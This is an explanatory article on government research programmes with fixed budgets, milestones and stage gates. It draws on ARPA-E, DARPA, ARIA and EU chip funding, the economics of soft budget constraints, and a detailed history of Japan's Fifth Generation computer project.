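# State-funded AI programmes with fixed budgets and milestones, and how they behave under competition between states

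## What is a state AI programme with a fixed budget and milestones?

A state AI programme is an effort to build an AI capability, with a government setting the goals and supplying a large part of the money. Companies, universities or public laboratories may do the work. Since the 1980s, governments have often launched such programmes with a fixed budget, an end date and a target result, frequently because another state was attempting something similar. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, had this form, as does the elimination contest that South Korea has run among its AI developers.

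A budget is fixed if a government announces or approves the sum in advance, for the whole programme or for one part of it. The government often ends up spending a different amount.

### The parts of a programme

The sponsor is the ministry or agency that sets the goal and pays. The performers are the teams that do the work; American research agencies use this term for the companies and laboratories they fund. One sponsor often pays several performers to work on the same problem using different technical approaches. According to *The DARPA Model*, a book on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the agency does this to learn which ideas work and to let the teams learn from each other.

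Sponsors usually divide the work into stages, each with its own goals, budget and end date. Within each stage, the teams doing the work must deliver promised results, called milestones, by set dates. Each stage ends with a gate, where the sponsor decides whether to continue, change or stop the work. The last milestone is often a demonstration, a public or official test in which a prototype must show the promised ability.

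Before a programme starts, DARPA makes its staff say how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. These are the last three of the eight questions in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, which is named after a former director.

A gate is a contractual power, and the clearest wording of one comes from energy research. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Department of Energy* (2026) quotes the standard terms of the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations. At the end of each budget period, the department may fund the next period, fund it with extra conditions, or fund nothing further. The performer has no claim to money beyond the current period.

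The review depends on staff, however, and that office lost 85 percent of them between January and June 2025, including everyone who independently assessed its projects. One performer submitted its papers for a gate in November 2024 and received a go-ahead letter in March 2025, but by July it still lacked the amended award. Performers waiting at a gate cannot start the next stage or draw its funding, so a lack of reviewers can delay a project that nobody has assessed.

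### Money, date and goal

A sponsor can fix how much it will pay, when the work must end, and what the work must achieve. It can reasonably fix all three for a familiar task, such as resurfacing a road. But in research, nobody knows at the start how hard the problem is. If the problem turns out harder than the plan assumed, the sponsor has to pay more, wait longer or accept less.

Accepting less is the hardest of these to see from outside. Suppose a ministry promises a machine that interprets any telephone call between two languages, and after five years the teams it funds demonstrate one that interprets only hotel bookings. The programme has ended on time and on budget, so only a reader who kept the original plan would notice that the goal had been lowered.

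Even outside research, big projects rarely meet their budget, schedule and expected benefits together. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, summarising their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, report that about 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent do both and deliver the expected benefits. Their database covers big projects of every kind, so these figures don't predict how AI programmes in particular will perform.

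Closer evidence comes from ARPA-E, an agency that the US government modelled on DARPA to fund energy technology. Its staff meet each funded team every quarter and rate the project green, yellow or red against its milestones. When a team misses a milestone, the staff and the team may lower the technical target, move the date or delete the milestone. When a team meets one easily, the staff may make later milestones harder. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) examined 440 completed projects. At least 45 percent had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes made within an existing milestone. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year. ARPA-E terminated 25 of the 440 projects early.

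Those averages suggest that deadlines are extended more readily than budgets. The average award was $2.3 million and a typical project lasted two to three years, so the extra money was roughly 9 percent of the award and the extra time roughly 20 percent of the project's length. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, also used the agency's internal data and found that staff changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. These are small projects that few people outside the field follow. A national programme whose minister has promised a demonstration by a certain year has much less freedom to delay, so its goal is more likely to change than its deadline.

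### Absolute and relative targets

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, by repeated calculation on data, until the model performs well. Compute means both the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and the chips that supply it. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time.

Training frontier AI models is expensive by the standards of a research grant. In October 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research, put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million (ARIA, 2024). That was about twice ARIA's funding for all 12 teams in its programme on cheaper AI hardware.

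An absolute target sets a fixed level of performance that does not change with what anyone else builds. A hypothetical example is a requirement that, within three years, a system must transcribe recorded court hearings with no more than three wrong words in every hundred.

A relative target defines a goal by comparison with others. Suppose a ministry demands that in two years a national model score at least 90 percent of what the world's best model scores on a named test. When the target is announced, the best model scores 60 and the national model 30. The planners take 90 percent of 60, get 54, and budget for a gain of 24 points. Two years later the best model scores 80, so the national model needs 72, a gain of 42 points. A team that made the budgeted gain of 24 points would score 54, or 67.5 percent of the best model's score, and miss the target.

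In general, the gain a team needs is *r* × *F* − *S*, where *r* is the required fraction, *F* is the best model's score at the deadline and *S* is the team's own score at the start. The sponsor chooses *r* and can measure *S*, but it has to guess *F*. For every point its guess is too low, the team must gain *r* more points on the same budget. In the invented case, the teams needed 75 percent more improvement than the budget had allowed for.

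However, a relative target behaves almost like an absolute one when the best model is close to the test's maximum score. If that model already scores 98 out of 100, a target of 90 percent of the best score can only rise from 88.2 to 90. The team can then catch up on the test while falling behind in abilities the test no longer measures.

Absolute targets can become outdated. The court transcriber may pass its test in the third year, when free software already does the job with fewer errors. ARIA's hardware programme met a version of this problem. In 2024 it set out to cut the cost of running large-scale AI by more than 1,000 times, but the difficulty of that target depends on which hardware is used for comparison. If commercial hardware becomes ten times cheaper during the research, a device that is 1,000 times cheaper than 2024 hardware will be only 100 times cheaper than current hardware.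 By early 2025, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), the agency was describing "moving targets", and it began to compare its new technologies continuously with a fast-moving commercial baseline.

A share of a world market is also a relative target. The European Union aims for 20 percent of global production value in cutting-edge microchips by 2030. Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission itself expected the bloc's overall share of the chip value chain to rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, even though European manufacturing capacity was due to grow. Other producers were also expanding, which limited the gain in Europe's share.

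### What "rival" can mean

A programme with a relative target usually has a rival in mind. The rival may be a state at war with the sponsor, in which case coming second could mean defeat. It may also be a peacetime military competitor whose weapons the sponsor fears it will one day have to face. DARPA works mostly with this second kind of rival in view. Its *Structured for innovation* describes the purpose of the agency's research, including its fixed-term programmes, as maintaining a technological advantage for the United States.

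The rival may instead be an economic competitor, a state whose companies want the same customers and engineers. Such a rival can also be an ally. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* named China, the European Union and South Korea as competitors that were raising their science spending. South Korea and most EU members are treaty allies of the United States. China is both an economic and a military competitor, and politicians who speak of "the race with China" do not always specify which contest they mean.

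Economic rivalry has been more effective at getting states to promise money than to provide it. Since 2002, amid worry about competitiveness, the US Congress has passed four laws setting out rising budgets for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) shows that Congress mostly provided less than those laws set out. After inflation, the foundation's 2025 funding was only $195 million above its 2003 level.

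### How public money arrives

That gap between the money promised and the money provided exists because public spending takes several steps. The American terms for these steps are the most precise, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines them in a guide. An authorization act permits a programme and may name a sum, but for most research Congress must still appropriate the money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. The agency then incurs an obligation, which is a legally binding commitment such as a signed contract. An outlay is the payment. Most appropriations lapse if the agency does not obligate them in time, and Congress can also rescind money not yet obligated.

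An agency can receive much less money than Congress authorizes. For 2025, Congress authorized $16.7 billion for the NSF but appropriated $9.06 billion. The president then cancelled $234 million that Congress had appropriated for large research facilities.

Where a legislature votes money annually, the budget for the later years of a multi-year plan is only an intention. If the legislature misses its deadline, a stopgap law typically continues last year's amount, so a programme that had planned to double in size stays the same size. The National Academies found that ARPA-E set aside the full cost of a project, often three years' worth, from a single year's appropriation, because Congress might cut the agency's funding to nothing the next year. DARPA had about ten times the budget and did not fear such a cut, so it could pay for projects year by year and plan over decades.

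Money described as "committed" may never be spent. The clean energy office had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects by November 2025. GAO explains that this figure counts the full federal share of every stage, including stages not yet approved at a gate, as if every project will succeed. By then the department had already announced the termination of 35 of the projects, worth up to $6.4 billion.

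Announced totals also include money that the sponsor does not provide. With matching funds, the sponsor pays only if performers or other bodies pay too. The clean energy office generally required performers to pay at least half the cost, while ARPA-E's usual minimum was between 5 and 20 percent. Former ARPA-E programme directors disagreed about the practice. One thought that it stretched federal money and showed that a company was serious, while another thought that it brought few benefits and discouraged companies from applying. In an extreme case, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that the Commission was responsible for only a small part of the funding announced under the EU Chips Act. Euronews put that part at €4.5 billion out of an estimated €86 billion, with member states and industry expected to provide the rest.

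Two funding announcements can include the same money. In June 2026 the UK government announced £120 million for an AI hardware programme and said that at least £20 million of it would expand a test laboratory backed by ARIA. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes the laboratory as backed by £50 million from the agency and £20 million from a government department. Adding the £120 million to the laboratory's £70 million therefore counts £20 million twice. The same plan also set aside £250 million to buy specialised chips as the most promising technologies mature, so that spending depends on engineering that has not yet succeeded.

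A programme's total budget can also grow. Data Center Dynamics reported at launch that ARIA's hardware programme would cost £42 million over four years, and ARIA now puts the total at nearly £100 million. Most of the increase is for a laboratory that ARIA added later, so it does not mean the original research ran over budget.

Some support is not given as cash. ARIA's laboratory gives young companies a place to test their hardware in full-size systems, and an AI programme can lend chips to the teams it funds. If a ministry lends a team 1,000 chips for six months, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, it can announce €8.7 million of support at a price of €2 per chip-hour or €13.1 million at €3, though the team receives the same amount of computing.

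### Four ways to end

A programme is complete when it has reached its planned end and the sponsor has tested the result against the original goals, even if the result fails that test.

A programme that quietly expires looks similar from the outside. The money runs out or the authorization lapses, the teams move on to other work, and nobody holds the final test. This appeals to officials partly because none of them has to decide that the programme failed.

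Cancellation is a decision to stop before the planned end, and it can take a long time to carry out. Months after the US energy department announced the first of its 35 terminations, only eight of the projects had begun to close down, and the office had not yet released any of the money. Some of the organisations doing the work were appealing.

In a replacement, the sponsor starts a new programme in the same field, often with many of the same people, and the old one stops. This is easy to confuse with a programme that is completed and then followed by a sequel. The National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) describes DARPA programmes as lasting three to five years and generally stopping at their planned end. A later programme on the same subject, perhaps under the same manager, may look like an extension, but the agency has made a new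 decision to start it. The first programme was completed rather than replaced if it had its final evaluation before the second began. Otherwise, the sponsor can replace the old goals before anyone has checked whether the performers met them.

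## Why do governments fund research in stages, and when do they stop?

A final evaluation shows whether a programme met its goals, but by then the sponsor has spent the money. A sponsor that divides the work into stages can find out earlier how the research is going and stop paying if the prospects are poor.

### Paying to find out

A hypothetical project costs 30 and has a 20 percent chance of success. It will be worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A sponsor that must commit all 30 at the start gets back 20 on average, a loss of 10.

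The sponsor could instead split the work into two stages. The first costs 5 and reveals whether the project will succeed, and the sponsor pays the other 25 only if it will. That happens one time in five, and the sponsor then gains 75 after subtracting the 25. The average gain is 0.2 × 75 − 5 = 10.

The technology and the odds are the same in both cases. Staging is worth 20 because, four times out of five, the sponsor keeps 25 that it would otherwise waste. If the second stage still costs 25, the sponsor should be willing to pay up to 15 for the first.

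Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general version of this argument. In their model, the sponsor pays for a project step by step, receives the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any point. Each step brings the project closer to completion and reveals more about what the result will be worth, though some steps only provide information. A seismic test, for example, does not change how much oil lies under a field, but a company that expects drilling to lose money may still sensibly pay for one, because a good result would lead it to drill.

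Their rule for continuing uses three quantities. *C* is the expected cost of finishing the project, and *μ* is the expected benefit on current information. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how far the true figure is likely to lie from the estimate. If *Y* is a random quantity that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*, the sponsor should continue as long as

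*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*]

The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over the cases in which *Y* is at least *μ*. With 25 still to spend and a *σ* of 10, the sponsor should continue if it expects a benefit of at least about 21. With a *σ* of 40, it should continue even if it expects a benefit of −11. A negative benefit means that the finished technology would be worse than what people already use. The sponsor could avoid that loss by stopping before the end, but it would still benefit if the research turned out much better than expected.

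High uncertainty makes it sensible to start projects that look poor, but the sponsor must expect to stop many of them. Roberts and Weitzman found that when such a project is close to the threshold for stopping, it deserves more money only if its results keep improving.

They also found that a sponsor that can choose the order of the work should start with the parts that resolve the most uncertainty per dollar. Aircraft developers do this when they test small models in wind tunnels. Uncertainty that the research cannot reduce does not affect the rule. A programme with a relative target faces a lot of this uncertainty, because a team can learn from laboratory tests how well its method works but little about what a rival will have built by the deadline.

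### Why sponsors keep paying

All of this assumes that the sponsor will stop when the results are bad. Suppose a sponsor has spent 25 on a project that should have ended by now, and the team says that another 20 will produce a result worth 22. The sponsor cannot recover the 25, so paying 20 to receive 22 looks like a gain of 2. The whole project would then cost 45 and return 22. That is a loss of 23, but stopping now would mean a loss of 25, so a sponsor could continue without being foolish or corrupt.

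Economists call this problem a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai introduced to describe state firms in socialist economies. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a funder's inability to keep an enterprise to a fixed budget. The enterprise can later get more money than the funder would have thought worthwhile at the start.

A funder's reluctance to stop projects also attracts poor ones, because applicants can predict it. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a lender that cannot tell quick, profitable projects from slow, unprofitable ones until it has made the first payment. The applicants know which kind they have. Those with slow projects gain personally if they finish, perhaps in reputation, and lose if the lender stops them halfway. They would stay away if they believed the lender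 would stop them, but they apply because they can see that it will prefer to continue.

One remedy in the model is to divide the money between two lenders, so that the first cannot pay for the second stage. The second lender cannot see how carefully the first supervised the project, and it demands a share of the return. The first lender therefore keeps less of the value its supervision adds, so it supervises less, and the finished project is worth less. If the project's value in the example falls from 22 to 18, nobody will pay 20 to complete it. Applicants with slow projects foresee this and do not apply.

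A government has more reason than a bank to continue a project. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that a government may value the project's jobs as well as its financial return. If a ministry values those jobs at 5, it would pay 20 to finish even the project whose result had fallen to 18.

A sponsor is under less pressure to continue a project when it has a good alternative use for the money. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglöf and Roland in which a bank stops rescuing bad projects once it has good enough new ones to fund. In the example, a sponsor that could invest the same 20 elsewhere and get back 30 would abandon the old project. An official who is allowed to spend a budget on only one programme has no such alternative.

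Sponsors could also accept a loss on one project to show future applicants that they will stop funding projects that miss their milestones. Maskin acknowledges that these models assume, without explaining why, that a reputation for toughness will not work. The theory shows why stopping is hard, but a sponsor that funds many programmes may be better able to stop one than the models imply.

Setting a deadline without being bound to enforce it can be worse than setting none. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) shows this in a model where an evaluator waits for evidence about a better-informed applicant.

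### Choosing carefully at the start

A sponsor that expects to have trouble stopping projects may try to avoid starting bad ones. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, studied what happens when sponsors rely on committees and expert reviews to screen out bad projects in advance, rather than stopping them at later stages as they should.

In an invented example, a sponsor funds a project that needs 5 for research and 20 for development, with an expected revenue of 30. Some projects later turn out to need another 15. The researchers learn whether theirs is one of them when they finish the research stage, but the sponsor does not. If it is, the sponsor should stop at that point, because finishing the project would cost 35 more and bring in 30. The researchers keep quiet, however, because they know that once the sponsor has paid for development,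 it will pay another 15 to receive 30.

Screening projects in advance avoids some of this waste, but it takes time and rejects some promising ideas. Qian and Xu also found that it may reduce the number of projects that a centralised economy pursues in parallel. These losses grow when less is known beforehand. Qian and Xu use this result to explain why centralised economies did badly in computing but not in nuclear or aerospace technology. Maskin and Xu explain that Soviet planners could rely on well-understood physics when they judged aerospace projects, whereas computer science was still a new field.

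The Soviet economy differed from market economies in many other ways, so this history is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. The reasoning is still relevant to AI programmes, because a committee will find it hard to choose the best AI method before anyone has tried the candidates at scale.

### Politics and demonstrations

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll gave a political explanation for weak gates in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They examined large American programmes to develop commercial technologies, including a supersonic airliner, a breeder reactor and synthetic fuels from coal. Early research employs few people, but building a full-size plant brings contracts and jobs to particular districts, whose politicians then defend the project. Politicians also face elections long before anyone can tell whether a new technology works, so they have reason to prefer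 visible construction to more years of testing. Construction can therefore start before the research justifies it, and the programme can then become harder to cancel as spending rises.

Hart (2017), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, summarises the book as concluding that demonstration projects almost inevitably become "technological turkeys". But Hart argues that clean energy needs such projects and that private investors will not pay for all of them. The book's cases come from the 1970s and early 1980s and are mostly very large, so they are better evidence about reactors and aircraft than about small research grants.

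A scheduled demonstration can also change what researchers work on. A team with six months left to build a machine that reads handwritten letters could improve the machine's reading of all handwriting, or adjust it to the kind of letters that officials will bring to the test. The second choice is more likely to produce a successful demonstration. For the same reason, the team may avoid a promising new component that might not be ready in time.

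This makes the test less informative. In the first example, let *f* be the share of hopeless projects that pass the first stage anyway. Hopeless projects are 80 percent of the total, and the sponsor wastes 25 on each one that passes, so its average result falls from 10 to 10 − 20*f*. If half of the hopeless projects pass, the sponsor breaks even on average. If all of them pass, it loses an average of 10, the same as if it had committed all the money at the start.

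A sponsor can reduce the problem by testing prototypes under conditions that the teams have not seen. However, poor performance in new conditions does not always come from tailoring a prototype to a demonstration. DARPA's robot vehicles of the 1980s had to drive in scheduled demonstrations, and small changes in the road or scenery easily confused them. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme, attributes this to the limits of computers and vision software.

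### The ARPA model

Some American agencies give one person the power both to start a programme and to stop its projects. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) calls this the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name. The agency hires a programme manager from a university, a company or elsewhere in government, usually for three to five years. The manager designs a programme, chooses the teams and decides how to change their projects as results come in. At ARPA-E, a typical programme might divide $30 million among ten teams. The agencies also have few layers of management and can hire outside the usual civil service rules.

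Managers have wide discretion over which proposals to fund. About half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen proposals by review score alone. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the 2017 assessment, adds that when two proposals had the same average score, managers were more likely to choose the one on which reviewers disagreed more. Disagreement suggests uncertainty, which in Roberts and Weitzman's model makes a project more worth starting, provided someone will stop it if the results are poor.

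Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model depend on each other, so a programme that lets managers choose risky projects may do badly if those managers cannot intervene later. They present this as an untested proposal. All four authors took part in the National Academies' review of ARPA-E, two as committee members and two as consultants.

Two features of the model might make stopping easier. A manager with ten teams can move money from a failing project to a better one. Managers also leave after a few years, and a successor has less reputation tied to a project that someone else chose. But the National Academies found that changes of manager did not make ARPA-E projects more likely to end early, after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. Seventy percent of the projects had at least one such change.

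### How ARPA-E uses its gates

Goldstein and Kearney's data for the National Academies cover the agency's first six years and include the colour ratings that managers gave each project every quarter. Of these ratings, 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A red rating meant the team had missed a major milestone and might not recover. Even so, a project rated red in one quarter had a 34 percent chance of a better rating in the next. Some projects had several red quarters in a row, recovered and ran to their planned end.

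A rule that automatically ended a project after two quarters rated red would have stopped some of these projects. The National Academies give the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months. A manager with discretion can wait for that researcher to return, but a struggling team can then also hope for an extension, which softens the budget constraint.

The results suggest that ARPA-E's managers respond to bad news. All but three of the projects they terminated ended on a red rating, and Azoulay and colleagues report that missing a major milestone made termination far more likely. Projects with good ratings were likely to receive bigger budgets.

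Termination was still rare. The 25 projects that ended early are 6 percent of the 440 in the National Academies' count. The same chapter also gives 234 as the number of projects completed by the end of 2015, so the share among completed projects could be as high as 11 percent. Either share seems low for an agency that deliberately chooses uncertain projects, but the projects are short, so a manager can also let a disappointing one finish and not fund more work.

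Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose managers had cut their budget or timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. The managers may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done harm. To tell which, researchers would need to compare these projects with equally weak ones that managers left alone.

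The evidence on how the funded companies fared later is mildly encouraging. In *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today), Goldstein disputes that ARPA-E's high-risk start-ups have done worse than those from safer programmes. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the underlying study left out start-ups that grew from university research.

### Small grants before large ones

The US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses provide a cleaner test of staging. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) uses the department's rankings of companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. Companies just above the cutoff for a grant should closely resemble those just below it, so any later difference between them probably comes from the grant.

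According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, the programme has two stages. A first grant of $150,000 pays for early testing, and its winners can then apply for a second grant of $1 million for later work, including a demonstration. The first grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent, and also increased patenting and revenue.

Howell concludes that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes, and that the award itself probably didn't sway investors. If so, the first stage produced evidence that someone could use to decide whether to spend more, as Roberts and Weitzman's theory requires. Here, private investors often made that decision instead of the government.

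The second grant was more than six times as large as the first but had almost no measurable effect. Howell's summary in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports only a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 percent of the first-stage winners never applied for a second grant. Howell found adverse selection, meaning that the companies that did apply tended to be the weaker prospects. A company that has already found private investors has less reason to seek government money and take on the paperwork that comes with it.

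A gate can therefore work badly even if reviewers judge every application correctly, because the best teams may have left. This is more likely in a field where private money is plentiful. The result concerns small energy companies near the cutoff, so it does not show that large second-stage grants always fail. A national programme whose teams have no other source of funds would not lose its best ones in this way.

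### When early tests stop good research

Gates can also end research that would have succeeded. If success in the first example were worth 300, committing all 30 at the start would gain 30 on average, and a perfect first-stage test would raise the gain to 50. A test that rejects every hopeless project but also half of the good ones would reduce the gain to 22.5, so the sponsor would do better to fund the whole project without a test.

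Several economic models predict mistakes of this kind. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the arrangement that discourages slow, bad projects also discourages slow, highly profitable ones. Capable applicants choose quick projects with modest returns because they doubt that anyone will fund the later stages of a slow one. In Bergemann and Hege's *The Financing of Innovation*, the researcher can divert the funder's money to other uses, and funding stops earlier than it should.

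Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two American funders of medical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets its scientists choose and change direction, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds projects with aims set in advance. The institute's scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified NIH-funded scientists. The funders differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of this gap came from freedom to change direction.

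In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA relied largely on picking good people and describing broad areas of interest. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, it more often set milestones that a team had to meet for its project to continue. The share of its funding going to university researchers fell by half in this period, but Tether was also moving the agency towards military applications, which would also have reduced that share.

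The case against early tests is strongest when early results are a poor guide to the final value. In Roberts and Weitzman's model, if most of the uncertainty lasts until the final steps, the sponsor should start a long project only if its prospects are good, and should almost always finish it once it is nearly complete. Their main results leave out sudden breakthroughs, which can make a project succeed after years without progress. A manager who judged such a project by its quarterly progress would probably cancel it.

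Gates also depend on measurable progress. Azoulay and colleagues say that the ARPA model suits young technologies with plenty of room to improve and a goal that managers can divide into measurable steps. They name an NIH initiative to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain as a poor fit, because nobody can measure what fraction of the brain scientists understand. By the same standard, a sponsor can sensibly set a gate for a computer chip that must reach a given speed, since an early prototype will show how far the design has to go. Setting one for a search for a new theory of how machines learn would be much harder.

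## How was Japan's Fifth Generation project planned, paced and closed?

The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project set a measurable target for the computer's speed. They also wanted computers that could understand speech, translate between languages and advise people on specialised problems, though nobody in 1981 knew how to build them. The project reached the target speed but fell well short of the other goals, and people still disagree about whether it succeeded.

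### From committee to institute

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored the project. At its request, the non-profit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) formed a committee in 1979, with members from universities, government laboratories and computer companies. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, who counted well over a hundred meetings of the committee and its subcommittee before they settled the plan at the end of 1981. They also discussed supercomputers, workstations and large databases, but they put reasoning from stored knowledge at the centre of the plan.

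Engineers had counted four generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to large-scale chips. The name "fifth generation" implied a different way of computing. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) argued that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and should start to lead. National pride also played a part. *The fifth generation project*, a visitor's report on the new institute, describes the research as a way to refute the accusation that Japan used foreign knowledge without contributing any of its own.

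MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers at a conference in October 1981. In 1982 it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) jointly with private companies. The companies lent researchers to ICOT, and MITI paid the whole research budget.

### Logic programming and the speed target

In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than carrying out steps the person has written as in ordinary programming. The facts might list every direct train between Japanese cities. One rule could state that a passenger can get from A to C if a direct train runs from A to B and the passenger can get from B to C. If a user asks whether a passenger can get from Sapporo to Nagasaki, the computer applies the rule repeatedly until it finds a route or has tried every train.

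Each application of a rule is one logical inference, and the planners measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference machine is a computer with hardware built to perform inferences quickly. The planners expected logic programs to suit parallel computers, in which many processors work at once, because the processors can divide up a search. If trains run from Sapporo to six cities, for example, six processors can each explore the routes from one of those cities. The planners aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that could run at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS.

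This was an absolute target and easy to test. But *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description of the final machines, gives their speed on "append", a short program that joins two lists. A machine can run append fast and still be unable to translate a letter, because nobody has written down the facts and rules that translation needs.

### Three stages

The plan allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The spending figures below are from Furukawa's account. Japanese fiscal years begin in April.

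| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Spending (billion yen) | Average per year (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | about 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | about 22 | 5.5 |
| Final, as first planned | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | about 21 | 7.0 |
| Extra year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |

ICOT's researchers began with Prolog, an existing logic programming language. They built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a workstation that ran logic programs on one processor. By 1986, according to the ICOT paper *Research and development*, they had also built Delta, a database machine that was their first step towards a separate computer for managing knowledge.

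Prolog then turned out to be a poor basis for parallel machines because it could not describe simultaneous activities. An ICOT researcher, Ueda, designed a new language that could, and ICOT made it the core of Kernel Language 1 (KL1). When several rules might apply, a Prolog program tries one and returns to the others if it fails, whereas a KL1 program commits to one and never tries the others. This makes the program easier to spread over many processors, but the programmer has to write any search through alternatives by hand. Furukawa considered the new language the most important achievement behind the project's success.

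The Multi-PSI was the intermediate-stage prototype. Tech Monitor reported that ICOT's milestone for it was 64 processors and 2 million LIPS by March 1989. That speed was one fiftieth of the lowest acceptable speed for the final machine, with three years of the plan left. ICOT saved time by reusing the PSI's processor and, according to *Multi-PSI*, had to develop only the network controller from scratch.

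ICOT finished the first version of PIMOS, the machine's operating system, about six months after the Multi-PSI. It had about 44,000 lines of code, all in KL1. These figures come from the project's official final evaluation, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993). In the final stage, ICOT developed five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM).

### How the goals changed

The planners of 1981 had expected to change course. They proposed to set and evaluate targets every three or four years and to regroup the research topics after strict yearly reviews. They wrote that detecting a dead end early was no less important than a success. Their report listed 26 research themes and six kinds of machine, and they meant to narrow the six kinds to three and then to one or two. By the final stage, ICOT was building only machines for logic programs, though it tried five designs.

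Some of the changes also made the goals easier. The original plan included computers that could handle speech and pictures as knowledge. ICOT later found that this would take an enormous store of organised background knowledge, and from the intermediate stage it concentrated on written language instead. It never built the speech and picture interfaces. The evaluation committee counted the original target for the separate knowledge machine as met because the PIM had a file system, the ordinary way a computer keeps data on disk.

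The application targets were specific. JIPDEC's report called for a translation system with 100,000 words, a typewriter that took dictation, and a program that played the board game Go at "grade 1", apparently the level of a strong amateur. ICOT compiled a Japanese dictionary of about 100,000 words, but the official evaluation lists no translation system among the results. The Go program played like an intermediate amateur and came fourth in the 1992 world computer Go championship. ICOT also added applications that were not in the first plan, including legal reasoning and protein analysis.

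The changes to the goals were often sensible. Once ICOT knew that speech needed far more knowledge than it could collect, insisting on a dictating typewriter would have wasted money. But the changes also gave the project's planners and researchers a large part in choosing the goals against which their work would later be judged.

### Was the budget fixed?

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, staff were to plan each stage in detail at the end of the one before, and the research budget was to depend on what they had achieved. MITI also had to negotiate each year's money with the Ministry of Finance. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the project's total at 54.15 billion yen. Histories usually give one total, which makes it look like a sum that MITI set aside in 1982.

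The 54.15 billion yen is therefore what Japan spent, and the project had no fixed budget in the strict sense. Its speed target and duration were much firmer. Whether the funding depended on results is harder to judge. Annual spending doubled between the first two stages and rose again in the third, as one would expect when researchers move from writing software to building large machines. ICOT gives no example of a stage in which poor results reduced the budget.

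Figures published abroad differ partly because of exchange rates. The New York Times reported $400 million in June 1992, while Ishikawa's total is $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* covers a longer period, 1982 to 1994, and gives a total of just under 57 billion yen. It converts this to only about $320 million, which implies a rate of about 178 yen to the dollar. It also puts the project's yearly spending at less than 1 percent of all research spending by Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry.

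### What the final machines could do

The largest model, PIM/p, reached 156 million LIPS with 512 processors, and PIM/m reached 153 million with 256. The evaluation committee called these the highest inference speeds in the world, about 100 times the speed of a large general-purpose computer.

Both machines ran well above 100 million LIPS, which the committee gave as the original target, but far below 1 billion, the top of the plan's range. PIM/p had twice as many processors as the other machine but ran at nearly the same speed, so each of its processors did about half as much work. *What is PIM?*, written while the machines were under development, had estimated about 250 million steps per second for the full PIM/p.

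The project's claim of about 1,000 processors refers to the total across its five models, which had 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors, or 1,056 altogether. ICOT never assembled a single machine with 1,000 processors.

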